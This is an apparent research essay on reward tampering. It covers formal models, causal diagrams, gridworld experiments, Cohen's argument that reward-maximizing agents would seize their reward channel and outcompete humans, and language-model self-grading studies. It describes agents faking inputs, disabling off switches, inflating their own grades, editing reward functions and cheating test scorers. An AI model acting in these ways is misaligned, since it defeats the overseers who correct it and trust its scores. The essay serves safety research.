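# Designing agents that have no reason to tamper with their own reward signal: formal properties, impossibility results and costs

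## Reward channels, causal diagrams and the properties asked of a safe agent

Reward tampering occurs when an artificial agent raises its score by acting on whatever produces the score, instead of doing the task the score stands for. AI safety researchers often call it wireheading. The usual illustration is a 1954 experiment in which James Olds and Peter Milner put an electrode into the pleasure centre of rats' brains and gave the rats a button that switched on the current. The rats pressed it until they forgot to eat and sleep.

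A software agent could in principle tamper with the program that computes its reward, the people who rate its work, or the sensors that report on the world. One response is to protect this machinery by isolating or encrypting it. Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, do not expect such protections to hold indefinitely, because a sufficiently capable agent may find ways around most of them. They prefer to change what the agent plans for instead, so that it gains nothing by tampering. Whether this can work, and with what drawbacks, depends on some definitions.

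### Reinforcement learning and its two rewards

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by reward. Its usual formal model is the Markov decision process, in which time runs in steps from 1 to $m$. At step $t$ the world is in a state $S_t$, the agent picks an action $A_t$, and the world moves to a new state $S_{t+1}$ with probability $T(S_{t+1} \mid S_t, A_t)$, which depends only on the current state and action. In each state the agent receives a numerical reward $R_t$. A policy $\pi(A_t \mid S_t)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. The standard agent looks for the policy that maximizes the expected sum of rewards, $\mathbb{E}[R_1 + \dots + R_m]$.

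How much of the world the state covers depends on the agent. For a robot vacuum cleaner, the positions of the dirt and furniture may be enough. For an agent that acts in the world at large, *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) suggests using the state of the entire universe, as described by physics. That state includes the programmers and the computer that runs the reward program. The textbook model doesn't account for this, because it treats the reward rule as correct, fixed and beyond the reach of any action.

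Everitt and colleagues therefore move the rule inside the model. They write reward as $R(S_t; \Theta)$, where $\Theta$ stands for the settings of the rule, such as how many points a given object earns. The rule installed at step $t$ has settings $\Theta_t$, and the rule that the designers had in mind has settings $\Theta_*$. This gives two rewards for the same state:

- observed reward, the number that the agent receives: $R_t = R(S_t; \Theta_t)$
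- intended reward, the number that it would receive under the rule the designers meant: $R_t^* = R(S_t; \Theta_*)$

The installed rule can change from one step to the next, with probability $P(\Theta_{t+1} \mid \Theta_t, \Theta_*, S_t, A_t)$. This probability depends on $\Theta_*$ because a user who knows what the task is may notice an error in the rule and fix it, and on $A_t$ because the agent's own action may also change the rule, not necessarily towards $\Theta_*$.

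Here, "measurement channel" means everything that carries information about the goal to the agent: sensors, raters, reward code and the links between them. Reward tampering is influence on this channel that makes the observed reward differ from the intended reward.

The agent cannot observe the intended reward directly. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) builds this into a suite of small test worlds. In each world, the agent receives a reward, but the researchers judge the agent by a separate performance function that is hidden from it. Researchers can write this function down for a toy world, but in a real deployment it exists only implicitly, in what the designers want, and neither they nor the agent can compute it. The designers have only the observed reward, which tampering inflates.

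### Tampering with the rule, tampering with its inputs, and gaming

Reward-function tampering means changing the rule that turns information into reward, or the feedback that trains the rule. Some versions of Super Mario have a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making a particular sequence of moves, and a capable agent could use it to set its own score. People often train the reward rule from ratings instead of writing it by hand, in which case an agent can change the rule by influencing the raters.

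Input tampering changes the information that the reward rule receives about the world, but not the rule itself. Everitt and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that discovers a bug in its GPS receiver, uses it to appear to be at the destination, and stops driving. In their model, the reward rule receives only an observation $O_t = O(S_t; \Theta_t^O)$ instead of the state, where $\Theta_t^O$ describes how the observation relates to the features of the world that matter for the task. Input tampering pushes $\Theta_t^O$ outside the range that the designers allowed for. They have to allow some range because ordinary actions also change $\Theta_t^O$. For example, a robot that turns its head changes how its camera picture relates to the room, but this isn't tampering.

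In gaming, by contrast, the agent leaves the reward channel alone and exploits a badly written rule. If the rule mistakenly gives high reward for some set of states, the agent only has to reach one of them. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) argues that gaming calls for more careful reward design, whereas tampering calls for architectures in which agents do not control their reward signals and cannot gain control of them.

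That rule of thumb is useful, but the line between tampering and gaming is not always clear. Everitt and colleagues class input tampering as a special kind of gaming, because the reward rule is unaltered but is applied to false information. The word "wireheading" is also used in different ways. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, uses it only for rewriting the reward code and lists feedback tampering and input tampering separately, while other authors use it for all three.

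A more basic difficulty is that nothing in physics marks off one part of the world as the reward rule. Everitt and colleagues deal with this by having the designers specify conditions under which the designers expect the installed rule to match the intended one, or at least come to match it. For example, the conditions might be that the agent does not edit the code or interfere with the feedback. Tampering with the rule then means influencing it by making one of these conditions fail. A list of states, actions and transition probabilities therefore cannot determine whether an act was tampering. Someone also has to specify which part of the world counts as the rule and what the agent may do to it.

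### Causal influence diagrams and the path test

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) observes that much of the early theory of tampering relied on philosophical argument, or on a mathematical model made for one kind of tampering at a time. Causal influence diagrams gave the field a common method. These diagrams represent a decision problem as nodes joined by arrows, with no loops. Square nodes are the agent's decisions, diamond-shaped nodes are the utilities whose expected sum it maximizes, and round nodes are everything else. A solid arrow marks a possible causal influence, and a dotted arrow into a decision marks information the agent has when it decides.

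The diagrams help to find an agent's instrumental goals, which are outcomes that the agent can bring about and that raise the quantity it optimizes. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) uses chess to show why both conditions matter. A chess program would always benefit from its opponent resigning immediately, but if the program has no way to cause this, the possibility doesn't affect its play. An analysis that considered only what would be useful would wrongly count the resignation as one of the program's instrumental goals.

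The main example is a lecturer who cares about test results and must decide whether to put a lecture online. The decision affects attendance, and attendance affects the results. Attendance therefore lies on a directed path from the decision to the utility, meaning a chain of arrows that all point forward. Student illness also affects attendance, but no arrow runs from the decision to illness. So the lecturer may have a reason to influence attendance but cannot have one to influence illness. Under this path test, influencing a variable $X$ can be an instrumental goal only if $X$ lies on a directed path from a decision to a utility.

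Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, state the idea exactly. Take a decision $D$, a variable $X$ and total utility $\mathcal{U}$. Let $X_d$ be the value that $X$ would have had if the agent had chosen $d$. Let $\mathcal{U}_{X_d}$ be the utility that results when this change in $X$, and no other effect of choosing $d$, carries through. The agent has an instrumental control incentive on $X$ if for every optimal policy $\pi^*$ there is some alternative $d$ with

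$$\mathbb{E}[\,\mathcal{U}_{X_d} - \mathcal{U} \mid o, \pi^*\,] \neq 0,$$

where $o$ is what the agent observes when it decides. In words, the change in $X$ alone would make a difference to the utility that the agent can expect. They prove that a diagram with a single decision admits such an incentive if and only if it contains a directed path from $D$ through $X$ to a utility.

The "only if" half has a short proof. If no path leads from $D$ to $X$, changing the decision doesn't change $X$, and if no path leads from $X$ to a utility, changing $X$ doesn't change the utility. Either way, the expected difference is zero for any probabilities in the problem. The "if" half shows only that, given a path, one can construct some set of probabilities under which the incentive exists. These may not be the probabilities of the actual problem, because an arrow only permits an influence, and the real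 mechanism may not depend on the variable at the arrow's tail.

This is why a diagram can prove that an instrumental goal is absent but never that one is present. In a simple case from the tampering literature, the installed rule already gives the maximum reward in every state. The diagram still has a path from action to rule to reward, but the agent has nothing to gain by changing the rule.

In problems with several decisions, if every path from a node to a utility runs through the agent's own later actions, the agent's only possible reason to influence that node is to make it more informative. For example, an agent might clean its camera lens because it will act better on a clear picture.

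The method also suggests repairing a design by changing the objective so that the unwanted path disappears. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt et al.) discusses a system that recommends posts and earns reward for clicks. The posts influence the user's opinions, and the opinions influence the clicks, so the system may have a reason to change the user's opinions (emotional users may be easier to predict). Rewarding the system instead for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's preferences removes the path through opinion. But if the model's training data already contain the effect of earlier posts on the user, the influence returns through the predictions.

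Two limits of the method affect every guarantee based on it. The diagrams do not show how strong an incentive is, and an analyst who leaves out a real arrow will get a false assurance. More importantly, the definition of an instrumental control incentive ignores side effects. Every optimal policy may change a variable in a particular way even though the change does not benefit the agent. An agent with no instrumental goal to tamper may therefore still damage its reward channel by accident.

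### Rocks and diamonds

Everitt and colleagues use a small gridworld as their running example. The agent moves one cell at a time and pushes rocks and diamonds by walking into them. The designers want diamonds in a goal area, but not rocks. In the plain version, the agent has no channel to tamper with, and its reward at each step is the number of diamonds in the goal area minus the number of rocks there.

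The version for reward-function tampering has one diamond, two rocks, a user and two switches that hold the settings of the reward rule:

$$R_t = \Theta_{\text{diamond},t} \cdot (\text{diamonds in goal area}) + \Theta_{\text{rock},t} \cdot (\text{rocks in goal area}).$$

Each setting is either +1 or −1, and it flips when the agent stands on its switch. The world starts with the wrong rule, which rewards rocks and penalizes diamonds. If the agent steps on the user's tile, the user sets both to the intended values, +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. The designers require that the agent not walk around the user or visit the switches.

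The formula gives the following rewards per step, on the assumption that the agent gets every object it is after into the goal area.

| What the agent does | Rule in force | Objects in goal area | Observed reward | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes the user, keeps off the switches | diamond +1, rock −1 | 1 diamond | 1 | 1 |
| Avoids the user, keeps off the switches | diamond −1, rock +1 | 2 rocks | 2 | −2 |
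| Avoids the user, flips the diamond switch | diamond +1, rock +1 | 1 diamond, 2 rocks | 3 | −1 |

An optimal standard agent sets both switches to +1 and collects everything. In the diagram of this world, the designers want the agent to use the path from action to state to reward, but another path runs from action to reward rule to reward. The standard objective does not distinguish between the two. The only outcome the designers want ranks last by observed reward.

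Actual learning algorithms behave as the analysis suggests, at least on this scale. Everitt and colleagues ran a variant of the world in which the agent can push the words that define the reward. A standard agent quickly learned that tampering increased its reward. It collected more reward than a redesigned agent that did not tamper, but did much worse on the number of diamonds.

Experiments in *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) suggest that a ceiling on reward may not make an agent less likely to tamper. The agents' reward saturated once an internal need was met, and some agents had an explicit action for tampering. On DoorKey, a gridworld puzzle, agents with that action solved the task in 2 of 80 runs, compared with 71 of 80 for agents without it. On a second puzzle the counts were 0 of 20 and 20 of 20, a larger drop than the 6 of 20 the experimenters had predicted. The worlds were tiny and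 the experimenters supplied the means of tampering, so the results are evidence of what a learner does with such an opportunity, but little evidence of how readily it would find one itself.

For input tampering, Everitt and colleagues change the gridworld again. The agent and the reward rule now share a view of only four tiles, and the rule bases reward on the diamonds in the latest view of the goal area. Two special tiles add a fake diamond or a fake rock to the view. The fakes move with the agent, like pictures taped to a camera lens. Trying to add a fifth fake removes them all.

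The agent can do the task in two moves, one up and one to the right, which push the real diamond into the goal area. The standard agent gets more reward if it visits the fake-diamond tile until all four tiles in view show a diamond and then walks to the goal area. This leaves the reward code unchanged, so a defence that guards only the code would not detect it. Sharing a view with the reward rule mildly discourages this behaviour, because the agent may need that view to find its way, and obscuring it for the rule also obscures it for the agent. This deterrent disappears if the agent and the rule have separate sensors.

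### Four properties, and a conflict between two of them

A design that solves the problem should have these properties:

1. The agent has no instrumental goal to alter the measurement channel.
2. The agent has no instrumental goal to shield the channel from legitimate correction.
3. The guarantee does not weaken as the agent becomes more capable.
4. The task still gets done.

The third property is the reason for working with incentives. A barrier to tampering works only as long as the agent cannot get around it. If tampering does nothing for the agent's objective, however, greater skill at pursuing that objective gives it no new reason to tamper, provided that the causal assumptions behind the diagram still hold. A more capable agent may break those assumptions by influencing things that the diagram shows as outside its influence.

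The fourth property rules out trivial solutions. An agent whose rule gives the maximum reward in every state has no reason to alter or protect that rule, however capable the agent is, but it also has no reason to do its task of pushing a diamond.

The second property is part of corrigibility. A corrigible agent accepts correction or shutdown without resisting or provoking it. One environment in DeepMind's *ai safety gridworlds*, the published code for the test suite, isolates this problem. The agent must cross a warehouse through a corridor where it has a 50% chance of being switched off for the rest of the episode. Reaching the goal earns 50 points and each step subtracts one, so an agent stuck in the corridor loses up to 100 points. The agent can take a detour to press a button that disables the off switch. The reward favours this detour, but the designers want an agent that neither seeks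 nor avoids interruption. When DeepMind (2017) tested two standard learning algorithms in this environment, A2C learned to press the button, while Rainbow DQN went straight to the goal.

The rocks and diamonds example shows how the first two properties can conflict. An agent that aims only to keep its current reward rule unchanged never touches the switches, but it also avoids the user, who is going to change the rule. It therefore spends the episode bringing in rocks, for an intended reward of −2 per step, which is worse than the tampering agent's −1.

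This conflict does not appear in the published code. In the rocks-and-diamonds world that DeepMind released, the reward rule is correct at the start and there is no user tile, so an agent that guards its rule will gather diamonds as intended. Guarding the rule is harmless exactly when the rule is already right, and a designer who was sure of that would not need to correct it later.

The path test alone cannot distinguish a correction by the user from a flipped switch, because both appear in the diagram as an arrow from the agent's action to the next reward rule. The difference between them lies in the designers' conditions. An agent with no stake in future rules has no reason to dodge the user, but it also has no reason to protect a correct rule from accidents. Everitt and colleagues leave the designer to decide whether it matters more that the agent protects its rule from accidents or that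 the user can change it.

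## Why an agent that plans for reward is expected to act on the reward channel

The gridworld agents tampered with their reward, but the experimenters had put the means of tampering a few steps away. It is less clear that an agent in a richer environment would look for such means, especially if its reward had always matched the task until then. The reasons to expect that it would are mainly theoretical.

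### The delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) describes an idealized agent with complete control over its own inputs. The agent is based on AIXI, a mathematical description of a perfect learner that considers every computable environment consistent with its experience. No computer could run such an agent, but it helps show what follows from pursuing a given quantity with unlimited skill.

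A "delusion box" sits between the agent and the world and runs a program $d_t$ that the agent can rewrite at every step. When the world produces the observation $o^e_t$, the agent receives $o_t = d_t(o^e_t)$. The initial program leaves observations unchanged. The program is not an input to the world, so the world cannot respond to the agent's choice of program.

Ring and Orseau compare four agents that differ in what they maximize.

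| Agent | What it maximizes | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | Total reward over a fixed number of steps, where the reward is part of the observation | Sets the reward to 1, the maximum |
| Goal-seeking | Early success at a goal defined by its observations | Feeds itself the shortest sequence of observations that counts as success |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next observation | Feeds itself a predictable sequence |
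| Knowledge-seeking | How much it can rule out about what the world might be | Does not use it consistently |

For the reinforcement-learning agent, the argument is a short calculation. Suppose the agent gives probability $P$ to the existence of the box and expects an average reward of $\bar r$ from working normally if the box exists. Using the box is worth at least $P \cdot 1$. Working normally is worth at most $P\bar r + (1-P)$, on the generous assumption that it earns full reward in every world without a box. The agent therefore uses the box at the latest when

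$$P > \frac{1}{2 - \bar r}.$$

If normal work earns 0.5 on average, the threshold is about 67%. If it earns 0.9, the threshold is about 91%. An agent that earns more from normal work needs more evidence before it switches, but the threshold stays below 100% unless normal work already earns full reward.

The goal-seeking agent may need much less evidence, because the value of success halves with each step of delay. If the real goal takes 10 steps and a fake success takes 3, the agent uses the box by the time $P$ exceeds $2^{3-10}$, which is less than 1%.

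The knowledge-seeking agent has little to gain from the box, because the box returns only what the agent's own program puts there. The agent cannot use these observations to learn which of the many possible worlds with a box it lives in, so it needs observations from the world itself. Ring and Orseau therefore suggest that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best model for a general artificial intelligence. However, it seems hard to put such an agent to work, since it has no interest in any task except learning. It also has a reason to prevent changes to its own code, because a modified agent might stop learning.

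Of the three agents that use the box, the goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents must replace their observations, so they can no longer see their environment. The reinforcement-learning agent only has to overwrite the reward, so it still sees everything else and can still plan.

Ring and Orseau present their results as "statements" supported by "arguments" rather than as theorems. They also assume that the agent has explored enough to think there is probably a "delusion box", which would let it alter its own inputs, and that it already values the reward number itself. A sceptic would especially want the second assumption explained, because designers intend the number only as a sign of something else.

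### A perfect measure, read by a camera

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, try to explain why an agent that plans for reward would act on the reward channel. They imagine a magic box (unrelated to the delusion box) that displays how good the world is, as a number between 0 and 1. The number is always right, so the designers don't have to worry about a badly written reward rule. The designers point a camera at the display, a program reads the digits, and the agent receives the result as its reward.

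In *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, Cohen says there is no clear way to turn the instruction "make the world better" into a program that selects actions accordingly. He has seen no convincing proposal, though he doesn't claim that it is impossible. Until someone finds a way, designers need a physical signal, and the agent has to learn from experience what the signal depends on.

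Two hypotheses fit that experience equally well:

- the display hypothesis: reward is the number that the box displays
- the camera hypothesis: reward is the number that the camera sees

These hypotheses make the same predictions as long as nothing comes between the box and the camera. The agent can tell them apart by holding a sheet of paper with a different number in front of the camera. Its reward will then match the number on the paper, which refutes the display hypothesis.

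Let $B_t$ be the number on the display and $C_t$ the number that the camera sees. Reward reaches the agent through the camera, so $r_t = C_t$ always. When $B_t = C_t$, both hypotheses predict the reward correctly, and the agent has no reason to change its relative confidence in them. When $B_t \neq C_t$, only the camera hypothesis predicts the reward correctly. Evidence can therefore favour the camera hypothesis but never the display hypothesis. Cohen and colleagues describe this as an inability to tell a message from its referent. The designers send a high reward to indicate that they like something about the world, and the agent may conclude that they liked the sending of the reward itself. A related difficulty underlies the no-free-lunch theorem for corrupted rewards, which the next section covers.

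The designers might try to teach the agent the difference by covering the camera themselves during training and pressing a button that means "this reward doesn't count". In the interview, Cohen replies that the camera hypothesis would still fit the evidence with a small amendment: reward is what the camera sees, unless someone has pressed the button. Each such lesson makes the camera hypothesis slightly more complicated and leaves the display hypothesis unchanged. An agent that prefers simple hypotheses might eventually stop considering the camera hypothesis, and Cohen would like others to study whether that could work. The lessons would only make the camera hypothesis look unlikely, though, and would not refute it.

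Cohen is not keen on the term "specification gaming" for this problem because it suggests that more careful specification would prevent the failure. In his example of the perfect display, the designers have specified exactly what they want, and the agent still intervenes in the physical process that delivers the reward.

### The assumptions and where they fail

Cohen gives six assumptions in the interview. The first four lead to tampering, and the last two extend the argument from tampering to a conflict with people.

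1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, which includes recognizing when information is worth paying for.
3. It does not start out regarding the display hypothesis as far more plausible than the camera hypothesis.
4. Testing the two hypotheses costs it little.
5. If the agent has a rich enough choice of actions, some plan open to it would probably let it take over the world.
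6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a less capable opponent in any game that it is possible to win.

Cohen defends the first assumption with the example of an agent that plays a long series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it has to work out within the first few plays what earns points in each new game. He is more cautious about the second assumption because he has designed an agent that violates it by planning pessimistically. He expects ordinary progress in reinforcement learning to produce agents that satisfy this assumption unless someone deliberately avoids it.

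The third and fourth assumptions matter most because they depend on the agent's situation as well as its ability. Cohen thinks the third fails for a chess program. "I get reward when I win" is a very simple hypothesis, while its rival has to include a planet, a computer on it that simulates a chess game, and some way for moves on the board to influence that computer. A rational agent would not spend any effort testing the rival. But an agent that works with computers, cameras and people needs a detailed model of such things anyway, so a hypothesis about its own camera adds little complexity. If this is right, the assumption becomes more plausible as an agent's work becomes more general, and good behaviour in narrow systems is weak evidence of how broad ones will behave.

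The fourth assumption fails for an agent that cares only about its next few rewards, because even a brief experiment uses up much of the time that matters to it. Cohen and colleagues look for remedies that make an assumption fail, including short planning horizons and imitation of people, which later sections cover.

### What one test is worth

A simplified calculation shows how the assumptions interact. Let $p$ be the probability that the agent gives to the camera hypothesis, $\bar r$ the average reward per step from honest work, $c$ the reward it gives up to run the test, and $N$ the number of steps left afterwards. If the display hypothesis turns out to be right, the agent goes back to work and has lost $c$. If the camera hypothesis is right, the agent can hold up a sheet of paper with a 1 on it and gain $1 - \bar r$ on every remaining step. The expected gain from the test is

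$$p\,N\,(1 - \bar r) - c,$$

so the test is worth running when

$$p > \frac{c}{N(1 - \bar r)}.$$

Suppose an agent earns 0.8 per step from honest work and would lose a full point of reward by testing. With 5 steps left, the test isn't worthwhile unless the agent is certain of the camera hypothesis. With 1,000 steps left, the test is worthwhile if the agent gives the hypothesis more than a 0.5% chance. With a million steps left, the threshold falls to 1 in 200,000. Cohen argues informally on the Effective Altruism Forum that even if the agent finds the intended reading of its reward quite a bit more plausible, tampering is worth trying just in case when the test loses little reward and the horizon is long.

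This leaves out the people nearby. Suppose that the test carries a probability $s$ that someone notices and switches the agent off for good. The expected gain becomes

$$N\big[(1-s)\,p\,(1-\bar r) - s\,\bar r\big] - c.$$

A longer horizon no longer makes the test worthwhile by itself, because it multiplies the possible loss as well as the possible gain. With $p = 0.01$ and $\bar r = 0.8$, the test is worthwhile only if the risk of shutdown is below about 1 in 400, however many steps remain. "Cheap" in the fourth assumption must therefore also mean unlikely to provoke a response. A capable agent could probably find a discreet test, but it would have more trouble hiding a sheet of paper that stays in front of the camera for years.

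### From tampering to guarding the channel

An agent that has confirmed the camera hypothesis will therefore guard against anything that could interrupt what the camera sees. Cohen and his co-authors list asteroids, cosmic rays and meddling humans in their summary for The Conversation. Using more energy for protection can always reduce the remaining risk a little. In the interview, Cohen gives the example of an agent that can reduce the chance of losing its maximum reward from one in a million to one in ten million. A person would stop long before that, because effort is unpleasant and resources have other uses. A reward maximizer would stop only if its reward included a penalty for effort or resource use, and the number that the camera sees includes no such penalty.

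People also need energy, for example to grow food. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* summarizes the conclusion that, if the fifth and sixth assumptions in the list above also hold, a sufficiently advanced agent would outcompete people for resources and leave them no energy.

The podcast's hosts objected that an agent clever enough to defend a camera against asteroids could surely take the easier route of editing the memory cell that holds its reward. Cohen replied that the agent would still have a motive for conflict. If it merely set the cell to its maximum, it could expect people to notice and turn it off, which would end the stream of reward. It would therefore have to protect the memory cell for the same reason it would have to protect the camera.

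Ring and Orseau reach a similar result in their own model when they let the environment rewrite the agent's code. In a simple case, the only possible replacement for the agent is a program that always sets the delusion box to output 0. The optimal reinforcement-learning agent then receives full reward for exactly as long as its code stays intact, so it behaves identically to an agent whose only aim is to survive. They note that a goal-seeking agent with a delusion box might also look for a safe state first, by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating.

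Cohen argues that supervision by other reward maximizers does not help much. If moderately capable agents watch over a very capable one, it can offer to secure maximum reward for all of them, and they have no reason to refuse. He expects two equally matched agents to cooperate too, because a defence against comets, for example, would protect the reward of both.

The last two assumptions are much harder to assess than the first four, because they concern what is physically and politically possible, and no experiment on present systems bears on them directly. One can accept that an agent would tamper with its reward channel and still deny that it could keep control of the channel against everyone else. Such an agent would fail at its task, and might be expensive, but people could switch it off. Cohen himself doubts that the argument works for agents of middling ability. An agent that cannot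 keep control of the channel will be shut down if it does anything that looks bad, so tampering openly would be a poor way to earn reward. It could therefore behave well for as long as it was weak, and its record would be poor evidence of what it would do later.

### Whether trained systems pursue reward at all

Everything so far concerns an agent that plans for reward. Most systems called reinforcement-learning agents are neural networks that an algorithm has adjusted using reward, which is different from planning for it. The AI safety researcher Alex Turner based his 2022 essay "Reward is not the optimization target" on this distinction, and the hosts of Hear This Idea asked Cohen about the essay.

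Turner's argument concerns policy-gradient methods, such as REINFORCE and PPO. In these methods, a network chooses actions, and the training program computes a reward and adjusts the network to make rewarded actions more likely in similar situations. The network need not receive the reward as an input or represent it. Reward determines which of the network's computations are strengthened, but it doesn't follow that the trained network aims at reward.

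A trainer might reward a robot by pressing a button each time it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever led to that result, such as recognizing rubbish and picking it up. If the robot later learned how the button works and could press it, doing so would train it to press the button more. But nothing in its history has strengthened a tendency to choose actions because they lead to button presses, so it has no motive to press the button. If it has come to care about tidy rooms, it even has a reason to leave the button alone, since pressing it might make the robot stop tidying.

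Turner thinks that selecting for high reward need not eventually produce an agent that seeks it. The argument that it must would also imply that people organize their lives around genetic fitness, since natural selection favoured it, but most people do not. Selecting for reward also selects equally strongly for everything that always accompanies reward. If an agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours "go to red things" as much as "get reward". Certain algorithms provably converge on the policy with the highest reward, but the proofs require the agent to try everything often enough, including tampering, which no sensible agent does outside toy worlds.

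Turner grants that an agent that stumbles on the reward button early in training will learn to press it. Most of the gridworld results in the previous section fit this case, because the worlds were small enough for an agent exploring at random to find a way to tamper.

Cohen answers that by "reward" he means any observation that the agent's algorithm treats as evidence about its goal. An agent that faces a series of new games has to watch something, such as the score, to learn what it should do in each. Whatever it watches is a physical signal that it can interfere with. A chatbot that has learned to seek the words "perfect, that's great" from its user could interfere with what its microphone picks up. Cohen also doubts that a system could get far more reward than any person without in some sense trying to. He considers evolution a slow and crude optimizer. It could not prepare people for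 sperm banks before sperm banks existed, whereas a training program with a model of the world can test a policy on situations that have not happened yet.

Given these answers, the two positions are closer than they first appear. Turner would say that the robot simply wants tidy rooms, while Cohen would say that it is convinced that reward comes from tidy rooms. For Cohen, both descriptions mean that the robot has a very strong built-in bias towards the intended hypothesis, which is a failure of his third assumption. So they disagree mainly about how often training produces such a bias, and whether it would last in a system capable enough to question it. Cohen expects the bias to fade because it would make agents worse at unfamiliar tasks, but this is a prediction about future training methods that the argument from the camera does not establish.

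The two claims also cover different systems. Cohen's argument applies most clearly to agents that model the consequences of their actions, plan far ahead and keep learning what is wanted while they work. Turner accepts that AIXI would tamper, but he does not think it resembles anything people will train. His claim applies best to a network that acts on learned habits and does not observe its reward once deployed. Cohen agrees that a policy can do well on some narrow tasks without reasoning about its goal. The contested cases in between are networks trained by reward that have become good at planning and at working out what the current task requires.

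Language models have led Turner to revise part of his view. He had assumed that a system would acquire its values before it had any concept of reward. But a language model is trained on text about reward, and about AI systems that seek it, before reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning could strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. In a later essay, *2025-Era Reward Hacking Does Not Show That Reward Is the Optimization Target*, he considers direct pursuit of reward more likely than he did in 2022, but still predicts that ordinary training will not produce it spontaneously.

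### Experiments with language models

*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (November 2025) reports the most direct test so far of a language model with control over its own reward. It first proves a lemma about when tampering is optimal. Suppose a tampering action is always available and always earns the maximum reward of 1, while task actions earn at most $r_{\text{task}} < 1$ on average. With a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 for future rewards, permanent tampering is worth $1/(1-\gamma)$. Taking a task action now and behaving optimally afterwards is worth at most $r_{\text{task}} + \gamma/(1-\gamma)$. The difference is at least $1 - r_{\text{task}}$, which is positive whatever the discount factor. Even a completely short-sighted agent therefore prefers to tamper, because tampering earns the maximum reward immediately and needs no preparation.

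They then trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks: classifying film reviews as positive or negative, single-digit arithmetic, and one-sentence summaries of news articles. Each run lasted 500 rounds. In one condition, the model graded its own answer, and the grade was its reward. In another, the model also graded itself, but its reward came from an external measure of accuracy. In the control condition, the model gave no grade and received the external reward. The two self-grading conditions used the same prompts, so any difference between them comes from the link between grade and reward.

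On summaries, the Llama model's reward rose to about 0.95 when it set its own reward, while its accuracy stayed near 0.05. In the control condition, reward and accuracy were both about 0.20. The experimenters measured grade inflation as the average grade minus the average accuracy:

| Task | Grade is the reward | Grade has no effect on reward |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | about 0.92 | about 0.55 |
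| Film reviews | about 0.20 | near zero or negative |

More than half of the inflation on summaries, 0.55, was present even when inflation earned no reward. Some of this may reflect the external measure, ROUGE, rather than overconfidence. ROUGE counts how many words a summary shares with a reference text, so a decent summary in different words can score low. The link to reward accounts for the remaining 0.37. That link did not always destroy performance on the task, since Mistral still got 75% of the arithmetic right while inflating its grades.

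The experiment shows that training will lead a model to exploit a reward channel that runs through its own output. It is weaker evidence about the dispute between Turner and Cohen. The experimenters used REINFORCE, one of the algorithms that Turner's essay discusses, and he would expect it to strengthen a habit of writing high grades. The models did not have to discover the channel, form a hypothesis about it or understand that it was a reward. A trained model that found a new way to raise its reward and used it at the expense of the task would be evidence for Cohen's side.

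Turner's later essay cites an Anthropic experiment that came closer to this. Anthropic trained its Claude model on a sequence of tasks that gradually led to an opportunity to edit its own reward function. The model edited the function in far fewer than 1% of about 33,000 trials. Turner takes this as support for his view, and it is some support, although the model still tampered occasionally after this training.

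He also distinguishes pursuit of reward from gaming, which is much more common in current models. For example, a model may write the expected test results into its code. A commenter on the essay's forum version accepts the distinction but finds it less reassuring. The commenter does not think that OpenAI's o3 model would short-circuit its reward if it could, but says it seems to want to "solve the task" in a sense that is closer to what earns reward than to what people intended, and that can include interfering with the test code. The commenter argues that if this tendency grows, it could make reinforcement learning unsafe for much the same reasons as a pure reward maximizer would.

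The OpenAI agents involved in the July 2026 break-in at the AI company Hugging Face spent days trying to get a test's scorer to accept cheated solutions, according to an investigation by the AI evaluation organisation METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research (summarized in Greenblatt, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). This behavior would fit either an agent determined to pass the test or one that values the score for its own sake.

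## Learning from a reward signal that may be corrupted

An agent that values its reward signal for its own sake has a reason to tamper with it. One alternative is an agent that treats the signal only as evidence of what its designers want. This agent gains nothing by faking the evidence, but it still has to work out which evidence to believe. Whether it can depends on how the observed reward relates to the intended reward, and on whether the agent has another source of information about the intended reward.

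### A decision process with corrupt rewards

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, describe the problem as a corrupt-reward Markov decision process. This is an ordinary decision process with finitely many states and rewards between 0 and 1, plus a corruption function $C$. If the intended reward in state $s$ is $R^*(s)$, the agent observes

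$$\hat R(s) = C_s(R^*(s)).$$

The subscript means that corruption can differ from state to state. In one of their examples, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading, so $C_{\text{shower}}(r) = 1$ for every $r$, while in an uncorrupted room $C_s(r) = r$. This is harder to deal with than random noise, which a robot can average out by taking many readings, because the shower gives the same wrong reading every time.

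The model represents every cause of corruption the same way, as a gap between $R^*$ and $\hat R$. The cause may be a software bug, a deceived supervisor, a hijacked channel or gaming of the reward, as when a boat-racing program loses every race because it circles in a lagoon to hit the same targets repeatedly.

The agent knows only that its world $\mu$ belongs to some class $\mathcal{M}$ of possible worlds, which may differ in their intended rewards and corruption functions. Let $G_t(\mu, \pi)$ be the total intended reward that policy $\pi$ can expect over $t$ steps from a given starting state. The regret of the policy is the intended reward that it loses compared with the best policy for that world:

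$$\text{Reg}(\mu, \pi, t) = \max_{\pi'} G_t(\mu, \pi') - G_t(\mu, \pi).$$

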